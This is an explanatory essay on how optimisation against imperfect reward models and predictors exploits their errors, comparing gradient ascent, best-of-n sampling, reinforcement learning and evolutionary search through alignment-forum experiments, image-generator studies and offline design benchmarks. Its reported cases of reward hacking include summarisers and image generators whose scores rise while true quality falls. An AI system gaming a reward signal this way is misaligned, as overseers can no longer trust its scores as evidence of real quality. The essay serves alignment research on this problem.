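# Gradient and sampling optimisation against a reward model trained on fixed data

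## The problem and the ways of searching

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good an output is, for instance how helpful a person would find a chatbot's answer. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores in place of people, who are too slow and expensive to rate everything a system produces during training. A safety grader works the same way but estimates only whether an output is safe. Similarly, engineers who design proteins or materials often cannot afford new experiments, so they fit a model to existing measurements and look for designs that the model scores above all of them. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods of that field.

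All these cases involve a search for outputs that score highly under a model that makes mistakes. The search may find an excellent output or a poor one that the model badly overrates, and no one can tell which from the score alone. Since 2019, AI alignment researchers have asked whether the danger depends on the search method, and in particular whether following the gradient of the score exploits the model's mistakes more than drawing many samples and keeping the highest-scoring one.

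V(x) is the true value of an output x, meaning how good it is by the designer's standard. The predictor U(x) is a model that estimates V(x) from data. Its error is W(x) = U(x) − V(x), so W is positive when the predictor overestimates the value of x. Since U = V + W, selecting outputs for high U selects partly for high V and partly for high W. If W were the same for every output, it would be harmless because it would not change the ranking. The problem comes from outputs with a larger W than their competitors.

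### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with text and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

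To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume a formula for how scores produce choices. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers output a to output b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^U(a) / (e^U(a) + e^U(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the recorded pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.05 if the chosen text leads by 3 and about 3.05 if it trails by 3, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

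The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its value, and a high score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The sum covers only the recorded pairs, so it has no term for an output that nobody compared.

### Why errors tend to grow away from the data

Near the training data, the comparisons determine U fairly well. Further away, U depends on how the model generalises, because many functions fit the comparisons about equally well but differ elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, which is wrong past some length that the data never reached.

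Optimisation pushes outputs towards these regions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model typically learns from the outputs of an early version of a system, then scores a version that moves ever further from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats the exploitation of reward models as a shift in distribution, in which the system's new outputs fall where the preference data hardly constrain the score. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with different amounts of optimisation, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but human ratings fell with more of it, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores were anti-correlated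 with human preference.

This tendency has exceptions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a training run in which a judge model supplied the reward on tasks with an answer key, so the researchers could check every answer. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, though the trained model's answers kept changing. The run was short, however, and judging whether an answer is right leaves less room for error than judging its quality. Distance from the reward model's training data can also be a misleading warning sign. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), language models with more conservative initial training wrote answers closer to that data, yet a group of reward models trained for the same job showed more uncertainty about those answers. This result counts against using distance as a stand-in for uncertainty, though uncertainty is not the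 same as error.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models do worse on preference datasets other than their own. This result is hard to interpret because the datasets differ in prompts, writing style and the instructions given to labellers. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from a change in V, because the new labellers wanted something else, rather than from growth in W.

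### Why a fixed dataset cannot repair them

With a fixed dataset, people can't rate the overrated outputs that the search finds, so the next round of training can't use such ratings to lower their scores. More training on the same pairs does not help, because those pairs don't include the overrated outputs. A held-out test set from the same source does not help either, because it tests U where U is already accurate.

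Christiano and colleagues normally gathered comparisons throughout training, based on the agent's current behaviour. To test the effect of removing this ongoing feedback, they ran a variant that gathered comparisons only at the start. The agent's behaviour moved beyond what the comparisons covered, and the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley went on and on. They concluded that human feedback has to continue during training. A larger initial dataset also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the best true gain available from a reward model grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

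The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in writing on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an experiment, the corresponding range, where the predicted score still rises while the true value falls, is called overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but fails on new examples of the kind of data it will be used on. A reward model that passes every test for overfitting can still become inaccurate when something is optimised against it.

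Not every error produces such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if W is random noise independent of V, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(W)) points. With equal variances, that is half a point. In their experiments true value did fall, which implies either noise that was not normally distributed or errors that worsen outside the training distribution. They expect the second to be the main cause.

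### Two questions about a search

The distinction between gradient and sampling methods combines two differences that can vary separately. The first is whether the search uses only the predictor's scores or also its gradient, meaning how U would change if the output changed slightly. The second is whether the search's candidates must stay near the data or may come from anywhere.

The clearest user of the slope is input-gradient ascent, which Kim and colleagues describe as the standard method in offline design. It starts from a known design and repeats the step

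x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇U(x(t))

where ∇U is the direction in which the score rises fastest and η sets the step size. Best-of-n needs no slope. It draws n outputs from a generator, the reference policy, and keeps the one with the highest score. Uniform random search also keeps the best of its draws, but takes them evenly from the whole space of outputs. Evolutionary search keeps the best members of a population, makes random changes to them and repeats.

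| Method | What it uses from the predictor | Where its candidates may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient ascent | The slope of U at the current output | Near the starting point at first, further off with more steps |
| Best-of-n | Scores only | Wherever the reference policy puts probability |
| Uniform random search | Scores only | Anywhere in the space |
| Evolutionary search | Scores only | Near the first population, further off with more generations |
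| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Scores only | Near the reference policy at first, further off with more updates unless a penalty holds it back |

The last row is the one that people most often misplace. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a language model against a reward model, and it does involve gradients. But they are gradients of the generator. If πθ(y) is the probability that a generator with parameters θ gives to an output y, the method estimates

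∇θ E[U(y)] = E[U(y) ∇θ log πθ(y)]

This kind of training samples some outputs, scores each one, and changes the parameters so that the high-scoring outputs become more likely. U enters only as a number that multiplies each term, and the method never computes how the score would change if a word in the text changed. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model returned one number for each finished summary, and the training algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) would have run the same way if a person had typed in that number. Christiano and colleagues used the same family of algorithms to train comparison agents on the real score of each Atari game, which has no slope to follow. An argument that gradient search is dangerous because it exploits the slope of U therefore needs further support before it applies to this kind of training.

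### A one-dimensional example

A toy case shows how much depends on the second question. Outputs are numbers between −10 and 10, and the training data lie between 0 and 1. The true value is V(x) = x up to 1 and V(x) = 2 − x beyond, so it peaks at 1. The predictor has learnt U(x) = x, except between 7.9 and 8.1, where it has a false peak with a score of 10. It is perfect on the training data, but beyond 1 its scores trend upward while the true value falls. No test on numbers between 0 and 1 would reveal the wrong trend or the false peak.

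The first method, uniform random search, makes 300 draws over the whole range. The false peak covers 0.2 out of 20, or 1% of the range, so the chance that at least one draw hits it is 1 − 0.99^300, about 95%. A draw that hits the peak scores higher than any draw outside it, but its true value is about −6. The other 5% of the time, the search picks the largest number drawn, which is usually close to 10 and has a true value near −8.

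The best of 300 draws from the data range, 0 to 1, is about 0.997 on average, and its true value is also about 0.997. More draws bring it closer to 1 but never past it. Like the previous search, this one samples outputs and uses only their scores, but it finds nearly the best possible output, whereas the previous search fails almost completely.

Input-gradient ascent can also improve or worsen the result, depending on when it stops. The slope of U is 1 along the path, so starting from x = 0.5 with η = 0.1, each step adds 0.1 to x. After 5 steps x = 1, the true optimum. After 10 steps the true value has fallen back to its starting value of 0.5. After 50 steps x = 5.5, the predicted score is 5.5 and the true value is −3.5. The method avoids the false peak for a long time because the slope at 0.5 carries no information about it, but the wrong trend in U is enough to ruin the result. The user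 has to know when to stop, and U can't be used to work that out.

Policy-gradient training behaves much the same here, though it doesn't use the slope of U. Suppose the generator draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and training adjusts only the mean. Larger numbers score higher, so each update moves the mean up. The formula above gives an average gradient of exactly 1 for U(x) = x, so with η = 0.1 the mean reaches about 5.5 after 50 updates, where the true value is again about −3.5.

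### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

Experiments on language models need some measure of how far optimisation has gone, and most use KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler). For an optimised distribution q and a reference policy p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = E[log(q(y) / p(y))], with y drawn from q

The KL divergence of the generator from the reference policy is zero when the two agree, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A generator that keeps only the top half of the reference policy's outputs has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Keeping only the top hundredth raises the divergence to about 4.6 nats.

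Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank every possible output by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that one draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on it. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log u under that density is −1/n, and so the divergence comes to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues used in their largest experiment, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

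The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide or tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, although much earlier work had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can do no more than pick the good one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the probability of each output times n² is far below 1, which is often true of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no answers. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also state the formula as a bound that is tight under some assumptions.

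KL divergence measures the distance from the reference policy, which may or may not resemble the training data. In the example, the formula gives 4.7 nats for both searches with 300 draws, although ties on the flat top of the false peak lower the true figure for the broad search to about 4.4. The searches end at different true values because their reference distributions differ. The search whose reference distribution covered only the training data ends at 0.997, and the broad search, whose reference distribution covered the whole range, ends at about −6.

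## The case that gradient search exploits errors more than sampling

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, posted a question on the Alignment Forum titled "How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?" He often thought of optimisation as drawing many samples and keeping the highest-scoring one, but suspected that this was a poor model of local search, which improves an output step by step. His intuition was that human approval remains a good guide to true value when someone picks from even a very large number of sampled plans, but becomes a bad guide when local search has shaped the plan. He expected local search to find changes that raise approval but do little for true value. He illustrated the worry with two procedures for designing a rocket, only one of which optimises the design against a model of human approval.

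Adversarial examples especially worried him. These are inputs, typically photographs, altered too slightly for a person to notice but in a way that makes a classifier confidently wrong. Attackers usually find them by following the gradient of the classifier's output, and random changes of the same size rarely have the same effect.

### Comparing outputs with the same score

One commenter objected that gradient search may simply optimise harder. Sampling until a plan passes a threshold yields a plan that barely passes, whereas local search produces one far above it. If errors grow with the score, the plan from local search will be worse just because the search went further. The commenter would have been about equally worried by the two plans if both had barely passed.

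Garrabrant's proposed experiment can separate this explanation from his own:

1. Choose a true value V and a predictor U, for example by training a neural network to copy V.
2. Draw one set of points at random.
3. Draw a second set in the same way, then improve each point by local search on U, either with some gradient steps or by taking the best of several nearby points.
4. Keep only the points in each set whose predicted score lies in a narrow band, and compare their average true value.

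Since V = U − W and both sets have the same score U, if the optimised points have a lower true value V, their error W must be larger by the same amount. If gradient search differed from sampling only in reaching higher scores, the two sets would have the same average true value within the band. A difference would mean that the average true value at a given score depends on the search method.

Best-of-n chooses among random draws by score alone, so it makes high scores more common without changing what outputs with a given score are like. An output that scores 0.9 has the same expected true value whether it was a single draw or the best of a hundred. Gradient search can change the expected true value at a given score because it constructs outputs that random drawing would hardly ever produce.

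Matching the two searches by effort would not work as well. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a follow-up post, points out that gradient search concentrates on one region and never ranks the outputs elsewhere, so its power is hard to express as a number of samples. The post also argues that a long search doesn't imply an extreme result, since the search may be inefficient. Extreme scores and extreme inputs are better warning signs.

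### The argument from dimension

Suppose that near some output the error is roughly linear, with a slope of length g. A step of length e straight up the slope raises the error by e·g. A random step of the same length raises it by e·g·c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the step and the slope. In d dimensions c averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, because a random step spreads its length over all d directions. The largest of n such draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average when d is large, so the best of n random steps gains about

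e·g·√(2 ln n / d)

With d = 10,000 and n = one million, the square root is about 0.05, so sampling a million random steps gives only about 5% of the gradient's gain. Extra samples hardly help, because n enters only through its logarithm. Reaching half the gradient's gain would take more than 10^500 samples.

Part of this gap arises because best-of-n ignores every score except the highest. A searcher without the slope could change one coordinate at a time and work out the whole slope from 10,001 scores, so a million scores would be enough for almost a hundred gradient steps. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, likewise note that an accurate estimate of a slope needs a number of samples proportional to the dimension. Access to the gradient therefore reduces the number of evaluations per step by a factor of about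 d, but a search using only scores could find the same directions with enough evaluations.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the search follows the slope of U, which is the slope of V plus the slope of W, so it climbs the true value too. Let the slope of V have length v and let the two slopes be at right angles, as unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space nearly are. Then the share of the score gain that consists of true value is

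v² / (v² + g²)

The best of n small random steps gains true value and error in the same proportion as a gradient step, on average, because selection by score favours steps along the slope of U and leaves the rest of the step to chance. If both searches start from the same output and gain the same score, they should gain the same true value. The argument from dimension therefore shows that gradient search gains more error per step, but also more true value in the same proportion, which is the commenter's point that it optimises harder.

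### Small errors with steep slopes

Gradient search does worse at equal scores only if the errors are steep compared with their size. When outputs are sampled from a wide distribution and selected by score, the size of the errors matters, as in Gao and colleagues' formula with the variances of V and W. For a gradient step, the squared lengths of the slopes replace the variances. An error that rises and falls over short distances can be small everywhere and still have a steep slope.

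Suppose the true value V has a standard deviation of 1 across outputs and a typical slope of 1, while the error W has a standard deviation of only 0.1 but a typical slope of 3. Best-of-n selection then gains about 0.99 points of true value for each point of score, but a gradient step gains only about 0.1, because nine tenths of the rise in score is error. The predictor would still do very well on a test set. Ordinary training does little to prevent such steep slopes in the error, because it penalises wrong scores at the training points but not wrong slopes between them.

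The size of the errors limits the harm, however. If W always stayed within ±0.3, two outputs with the same score could differ in true value by at most 0.6, no matter how steep the errors were. A gradient search that kept raising the score would soon reach the limit of W, and any further gain would have to come from V. Serious harm therefore requires rare outputs that have very large errors and can be reached by climbing from ordinary outputs. Adversarial examples show that some image classifiers have errors of this kind.

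### Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, ran Garrabrant's test with Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and posted the result as an answer to the question. Their true value was the output of a small neural network with 10 inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1. It had three hidden layers of 10 neurons with tanh activations, which are smooth S-shaped functions. Untrained networks were so smooth that a predictor learnt them very easily, so the two first trained this one for 5,000 steps on 1,023 random data points to make it more varied.

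The researchers trained the predictor, which had the same architecture, for 1,000 steps on the true values of 50 points drawn uniformly from the input range. Then they drew a million points uniformly and recorded the predicted and true value of each. They moved each point by 50 gradient steps on the predictor and recorded both values again. They sorted the points into buckets by predicted score, with a radius of 0.01, and in each bucket subtracted the average true value of the random points from that of the optimised points. They repeated the procedure 10 times with new networks and averaged the results.

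Gradient-optimised points fairly consistently had lower true value than random points with the same predicted score. Two checks supported the method. Within each bucket, the two sets' average predicted scores differed by at most 0.01, so a mismatch in scores was unlikely to explain the result. Taking the best of 100 random points instead of using gradient steps made the difference disappear, as it should for a method that selects by score alone.

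This is direct evidence for Garrabrant's intuition. High dimension can't explain the result, because with only 10 inputs, the best of a million random steps would achieve more than 90% of the gain of a gradient step. It is more likely that the predictor had learnt the slopes badly. Fitting it to the slopes of the true value, instead of to the true value itself, changed the sign of the difference.

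The experiment is less informative about errors that grow with distance from the data. The training points covered the whole range evenly, so no region was systematically left out. Fifty points are few for a 10-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 corners, but the gaps lie among the training points, not beyond them. Some of the optimised points may have left the cube, since Hubinger's account mentions no rule to keep them inside. If so, part of the shortfall came from extrapolation.

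### Direct reward gradients in image generators

Image generators offer a more realistic test. The usual ones are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. Unlike a word in a text, a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so a developer can compute how the reward model's score responds to a slight change in the picture and trace that back through the generator. ReFL and DRaFT use this gradient to change the generator's parameters, while other methods, such as ReNO, change only the starting noise of each image.

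*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier paper's hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to exploiting reward errors than reinforcement learning because they use the reward's gradient directly. It also reports that DRaFT's developers sometimes saw their trained generators lose variety and produce visual patterns specific to the reward. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), stopping such methods early prevents the collapse in quality but doesn't remove its cause.

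*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces the exploitation of errors without retraining the reward model. It follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward, obtained by slightly perturbing the generated images and the generator's parameters. Each kind of perturbation reduced exploitation, and combining them reduced it further. This fits the account of small, steep errors, because smoothing out the reward's narrow peaks should have made little difference if they were harmless.

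Chang and Ye come closest to Garrabrant's test, although they designed their experiment to promote a new method, ZeNOVA, which searches for better starting noise using only scores. They compared it with best-of-K (their name for best-of-n), with other methods that use only scores, and with three that use the exact slope: ReNO, ORIGEN and MoNO. In one set of runs all the methods optimised ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, on 200 prompts. The score-based search methods had 400 evaluations per image, and the slope-based ones had 400 steps. Chang and Ye then scored the results with PickScore, another model of human preference, which none of the methods had optimised in those runs. Among the methods they tested on two generators, several reached almost the same ImageReward:

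| Generator | Method | Exact slope? | ImageReward (optimised) | PickScore (check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | No optimisation | – | 1.05 | 22.88 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Best-of-K | No | 1.69 | 23.28 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Exponential map | No | 1.65 | 23.22 |
| SDXL-Turbo | MoNO | Yes | 1.68 | 23.02 |
| SDXL-Turbo | ZeNOVA | No | 1.81 | 23.36 |
| SDXL-Turbo | ORIGEN | Yes | 1.82 | 21.18 |
| DMD2 | No optimisation | – | 0.57 | 21.43 |
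| DMD2 | NES | No | 1.30 | 21.80 |
| DMD2 | MoNO | Yes | 1.28 | 21.07 |
| DMD2 | Exponential map | No | 1.41 | 21.90 |
| DMD2 | ReNO | Yes | 1.38 | 20.99 |

When methods optimised ImageReward and reached similar scores, those using the exact gradient always had lower PickScores. On SDXL-Turbo, best-of-K raised PickScore by 0.40 and MoNO raised it by 0.14, while ORIGEN lowered it by 1.70. On DMD2, MoNO and ReNO both ended with lower PickScores than the generator's unoptimised images. The evidence is less clear when PickScore is optimised and ImageReward is the check. On SDXL-Turbo, all three gradient methods then reached higher PickScores than any other method, so they can't be compared with the others at similar PickScores. ORIGEN also beat best-of-K on ImageReward, by 0.93 to 0.89.

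The score-only methods in the table, except best-of-K, are also local searches. They try small random changes to the noise and use the scores to estimate a direction of improvement. The exponential-map method moves the noise along a sphere, much as MoNO does, but uses an estimated slope instead of the exact one. On average, the simplest such estimate equals the slope of a smoothed reward, which averages over the random changes and so flattens the narrowest peaks. These results are therefore evidence against using the exact slope of the reward more than against local search in general.

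Part of the difference may come from how far the noise strays from what the generator was trained on. Generators learn from random noise, which in d dimensions nearly always has a length close to √d. *CARINOX* (2025), which combines gradient ascent on the noise with drawing many noises, warns that noise of other lengths may be unlike the generator's training inputs. Chang and Ye saw this happen in a search that used only scores. When they replaced the exact gradient with a rough estimate from a few samples, the noise drifted from its usual length and the images degraded badly. ZeNOVA discourages this drift, which may account for some of its lead over ORIGEN. Drift explains MoNO's results less convincingly, since MoNO also constrains the noise.

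The comparison has other weaknesses. It matches average scores, whereas Garrabrant's test matches individual outputs, and PickScore is a learned model that may share some of ImageReward's errors. The choice of judge can matter a lot. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared one image from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 from the original generator, chosen by a separate vision-language model. People judged the trained generator's image correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points. The lead was 10.8 points with an automatic judge similar to the training reward, but there was no lead with one similar to the model that chose among the 16 images.

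Reinforcement learning also exploits the reward model's errors, even though it uses only the model's scores and not its slope. If the slope were the main cause of exploitation, reinforcement learning should be much safer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found unrealistic images full of artefacts under a wide range of rewards. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score from the HPSv2 reward model kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with heavily oversaturated colours. The paper's explanation, which doesn't involve the slope, is that the training algorithm compares each image's score with those of other images for the same prompt and divides the difference by the spread of the scores. When the scores are nearly equal, this turns tiny differences into strong training signals.

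Even among reinforcement learning methods, results at the same reward vary widely. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with each of seven methods until a model of aesthetic quality scored its images at about 6.0, then applied 12 other measures. Scores on one of these, ImageReward, ranged from 0.68 to 1.00, compared with 0.92 before training. A comparison of one gradient method with one reinforcement learning method could therefore reflect other details of the two algorithms more than whether they use the reward model's gradient.

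No published experiment appears to have optimised one image reward to the same score by direct gradients, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and then had people judge the results. Bhatnagar's study and Yan and colleagues' study include no direct gradients, while Chang and Ye include no reinforcement learning. *MIRA* (2025) addresses the exploitation of errors in noise optimisation, but leaves sampling methods out of its main comparison as a separate line of work.

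## The case for local search from the data over broad search

Two people who replied to Garrabrant thought local search could well be the safer method. Their case is strongest when the designer already has some good measured examples. An optimiser that starts from the best of these and takes a few short steps stays where the measurements constrain the predictor. A search over the whole space draws mostly from regions without measurements and keeps the highest-scoring draw, which favours the largest overestimates.

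Good outputs are also rare away from the data. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) built *Design-Bench*, a set of test problems for offline design that includes robot bodies, DNA sequences and superconducting materials. For some of these problems, they drew 3,200 designs uniformly from the whole space, and these generally had lower true values than the best design in the dataset. If hardly any candidates are excellent, most of those that a reward model scores as excellent are likely to be overrated.

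### Wide and narrow peaks

The basin of a peak is the set of starting points from which a climb ends at that peak. One reply compared local search to water flowing downhill in the United States. Water from a random place is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because a huge network of rivers leads to the Mississippi. Random sampling is unaffected by such networks and is equally likely to land in any two regions of equal area.

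Suppose a true peak and a false peak reach the same score, and the top of each covers 0.1% of the space. The true peak's basin covers 40% of the space, and the false peak's covers 1%. Half of the random draws that reach the top score are on the false peak, but only one in 41 of the climbs that reach it from random starting points ends on the false peak. Garrabrant's test would therefore favour local search.

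According to the reply, Garrabrant's rocket example should work this way. A working rocket has many nearly working rockets around it, so local search can reach it from many directions. A design that wins approval by spelling out a message to the experimenter would stop working if changed slightly, so few local searches would lead to it.

The advantage disappears if the searcher makes many climbs from random starting points across the space. Every point on top of the false peak is also in its basin, so a climb from a random start reaches the peak at least as often as a random draw lands on it. In the example, a climb reaches it 1% of the time and a draw lands on it 0.1% of the time. If the false peak is slightly higher than the other peak, the best of 300 climbs is on it about 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the best of 300 draws. The basin argument therefore supports local search only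 when it makes a few climbs from known good examples.

The case for local search also assumes that false peaks have small basins. If the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases, climbs will find them, while random draws rarely will. With some image classifiers, for example, a short climb from an ordinary photograph reaches an adversarial example. True peaks can be narrow too. Trabucco and colleagues found that slightly changing the angle of one leg could badly reduce a simulated robot's performance.

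When a predictor's errors grow with distance from the data, even a distant false peak can have a large basin of attraction. In the one-dimensional example, the predictor wrongly slopes upward all the way from the data to the false peak, and a climb from x = 0.5 reaches it in 74 steps.

### Climbing the score and the true value

The second reply concerned slopes. Since U = V + W, a small change in the output changes the score by dU = dV + dW, and so

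cov(dU, dV) = Var(dV) + cov(dW, dV)

If the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the covariance is Var(dV), which is positive. Changes that raise the score therefore tend to raise the true value, even when the error is steeper than the true value.

A short step of η∇U raises the true value V by about η∇U·∇V. If the slopes of V and the error are at right angles, and the slope of V has length v, this gain is ηv², however steep the error is. With the slopes used earlier, 1 for the true value and 3 for the error, the step gains η points of true value, the same as a step of η∇V. But the error's slope makes the score rise by 10η and moves the output about 3.2 times as far, which takes it further from the data.

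This partly reconciles the two sides. Steep errors in the reward model make gradient search do badly when methods are compared at equal scores, but taking a small, fixed number of steps and ignoring the final score still yields the gain in true reward.

The reply also predicted that the highest-scoring results of gradient search would beat those of sampling. Even if W is full of spikes, the highest scores should belong to points that are on a spike and also high on V. The reply added that this requires errors of roughly constant size. If errors are larger off-distribution, the top results may be points far from the data with large errors.

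The assumption of uncorrelated slopes also fails far from the data. Suppose the training data no longer constrain U there, so its slope is unrelated to V's. Then cov(dU, dV) = 0, and the equation gives cov(dW, dV) = −Var(dV). The error tends to fall where the true value rises, and climbing U does not increase V on average. The result is worse still if U continues a trend that V no longer follows, as happens beyond x = 1 in the one-dimensional example.

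Even near the data, the argument applies only to the early part of a climb. At a peak of U, the slope of U is zero, so the slopes of V and W are exactly opposite, even if they were unrelated at the start of the climb.

### Training the predictor on slopes

In their second experiment, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen tested a predictor with better slopes. They kept the set-up in which gradient search had done worse than sampling, but trained the predictor to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. Among points with the same predicted score, those that had taken 50 gradient steps now had a higher average true value than random ones.

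A likely reason is that random points with high scores tend to be overestimated, since overestimation helped them reach those scores. When a local search climbs along accurate slopes, true value rises as much as the score, so the error at the end is about the same as at the start. The starting point was not chosen for its score, so it was not selected for overestimation.

The reversal shows that gradient search isn't always worse at equal scores, but the second predictor also had more information. Each gradient has 10 numbers, one per input, so 50 points supplied 500 numbers instead of 50. The researchers could compute those gradients because their true function was a neural network, whereas laboratory measurements and human ratings don't come with gradients.

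Differences between measurements can partly replace it. For two designs x and x′,

V(x′) − V(x) = (x′ − x) · (average of ∇V along the line from x to x′)

Suppose a design has a true value of 1.0. Raising its first input by 0.1 gives a value of 1.2, and raising its second input by 0.1 instead gives 0.9. The estimated slopes are 2 and −1. Each pair of designs gives the slope in only one direction, so estimating the full gradient for a design described by 86 numbers takes at least 86 suitable neighbours. The points must also be close together. In the one-dimensional example, V is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so the average slope between them is zero, although the true slope is 1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second.

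*Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation in a method called MATCH-OPT. The method sorts the data into bins by measured value and picks one design from each bin to form a path of rising values. For each neighbouring pair on the path, it trains the predictor to reduce the squared gap between the measured difference in value and the difference that the predictor's slopes imply. It also adds the usual penalty for errors in the predicted values, which improved results on four of six test problems.

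Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, developed a similar method and pointed out that the equation also holds for U, so the difference implied by the predictor's slopes simplifies to U(x′) − U(x). The mismatch is therefore the change in W between the two designs, and an error that is the same everywhere adds nothing to it. Averaged over all possible pairs, the squared mismatch is exactly twice the variance of W, which ordinary training already reduces, apart from a constant. Any benefit must therefore come from the choice of pairs. Momeni and colleagues pair each design with its nearest neighbours, which gives more weight to local slopes, whereas MATCH-OPT pairs designs that are close in value but may be far apart in the design space.

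Momeni and colleagues tested their method by minimising an objective on a simulated network of oscillators. After 200 steps without extra local samples, the objective reached 0.131 with gradients from an ordinary predictor, 0.081 with gradients from their predictor and 0.048 with exact gradients. However, the search evaluated the true function as it went and used the predictor only for gradients, so this isn't a test of optimisation from fixed data.

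In Hoang and colleagues' own test of slope accuracy, MATCH-OPT and an ordinary predictor did equally well on points from the training distribution, while MATCH-OPT did better on points from other distributions. But those distributions were narrower than the training distribution, so the test points lay nearer the centre of the data. The test therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the slopes are when a search climbs outwards.

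The method also needs plenty of data. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, found that errors in the estimated slopes rose sharply as they reduced the training set for a four-dimensional test function. Their successor to MATCH-OPT, OptBias, fits many smooth functions to the measurements and climbs and descends each one to create artificial training paths. It trains a predictor on those paths, then adjusts it using the real data. They report that OptBias found better designs from small datasets than earlier methods did. The artificial paths contain no new measurements, so the gain depends on the true function resembling the smooth ones.

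### Gradient ascent and evolutionary search on design problems

Trabucco and colleagues compared several optimisers on eight problems, and for most of these they withheld the best designs from the training data. Each optimiser proposed 128 designs, whose true values they found from a simulation, a table of measurements or a model trained on more data. They scaled the values so that 0 was the worst in the full dataset and 1 was the best, and averaged the results over eight runs.

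Gradient ascent started from the 128 best designs in the training data and took 200 steps. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws designs from a normal distribution, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method. These are the true values of the best design that each method proposed:

| Problem | Best in training data | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | REINFORCE |
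|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.164 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.985 | −1.895 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.465 | 0.481 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 | 0.266 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.724 | 0.562 |
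| Hopper robot controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.604 | −0.020 |

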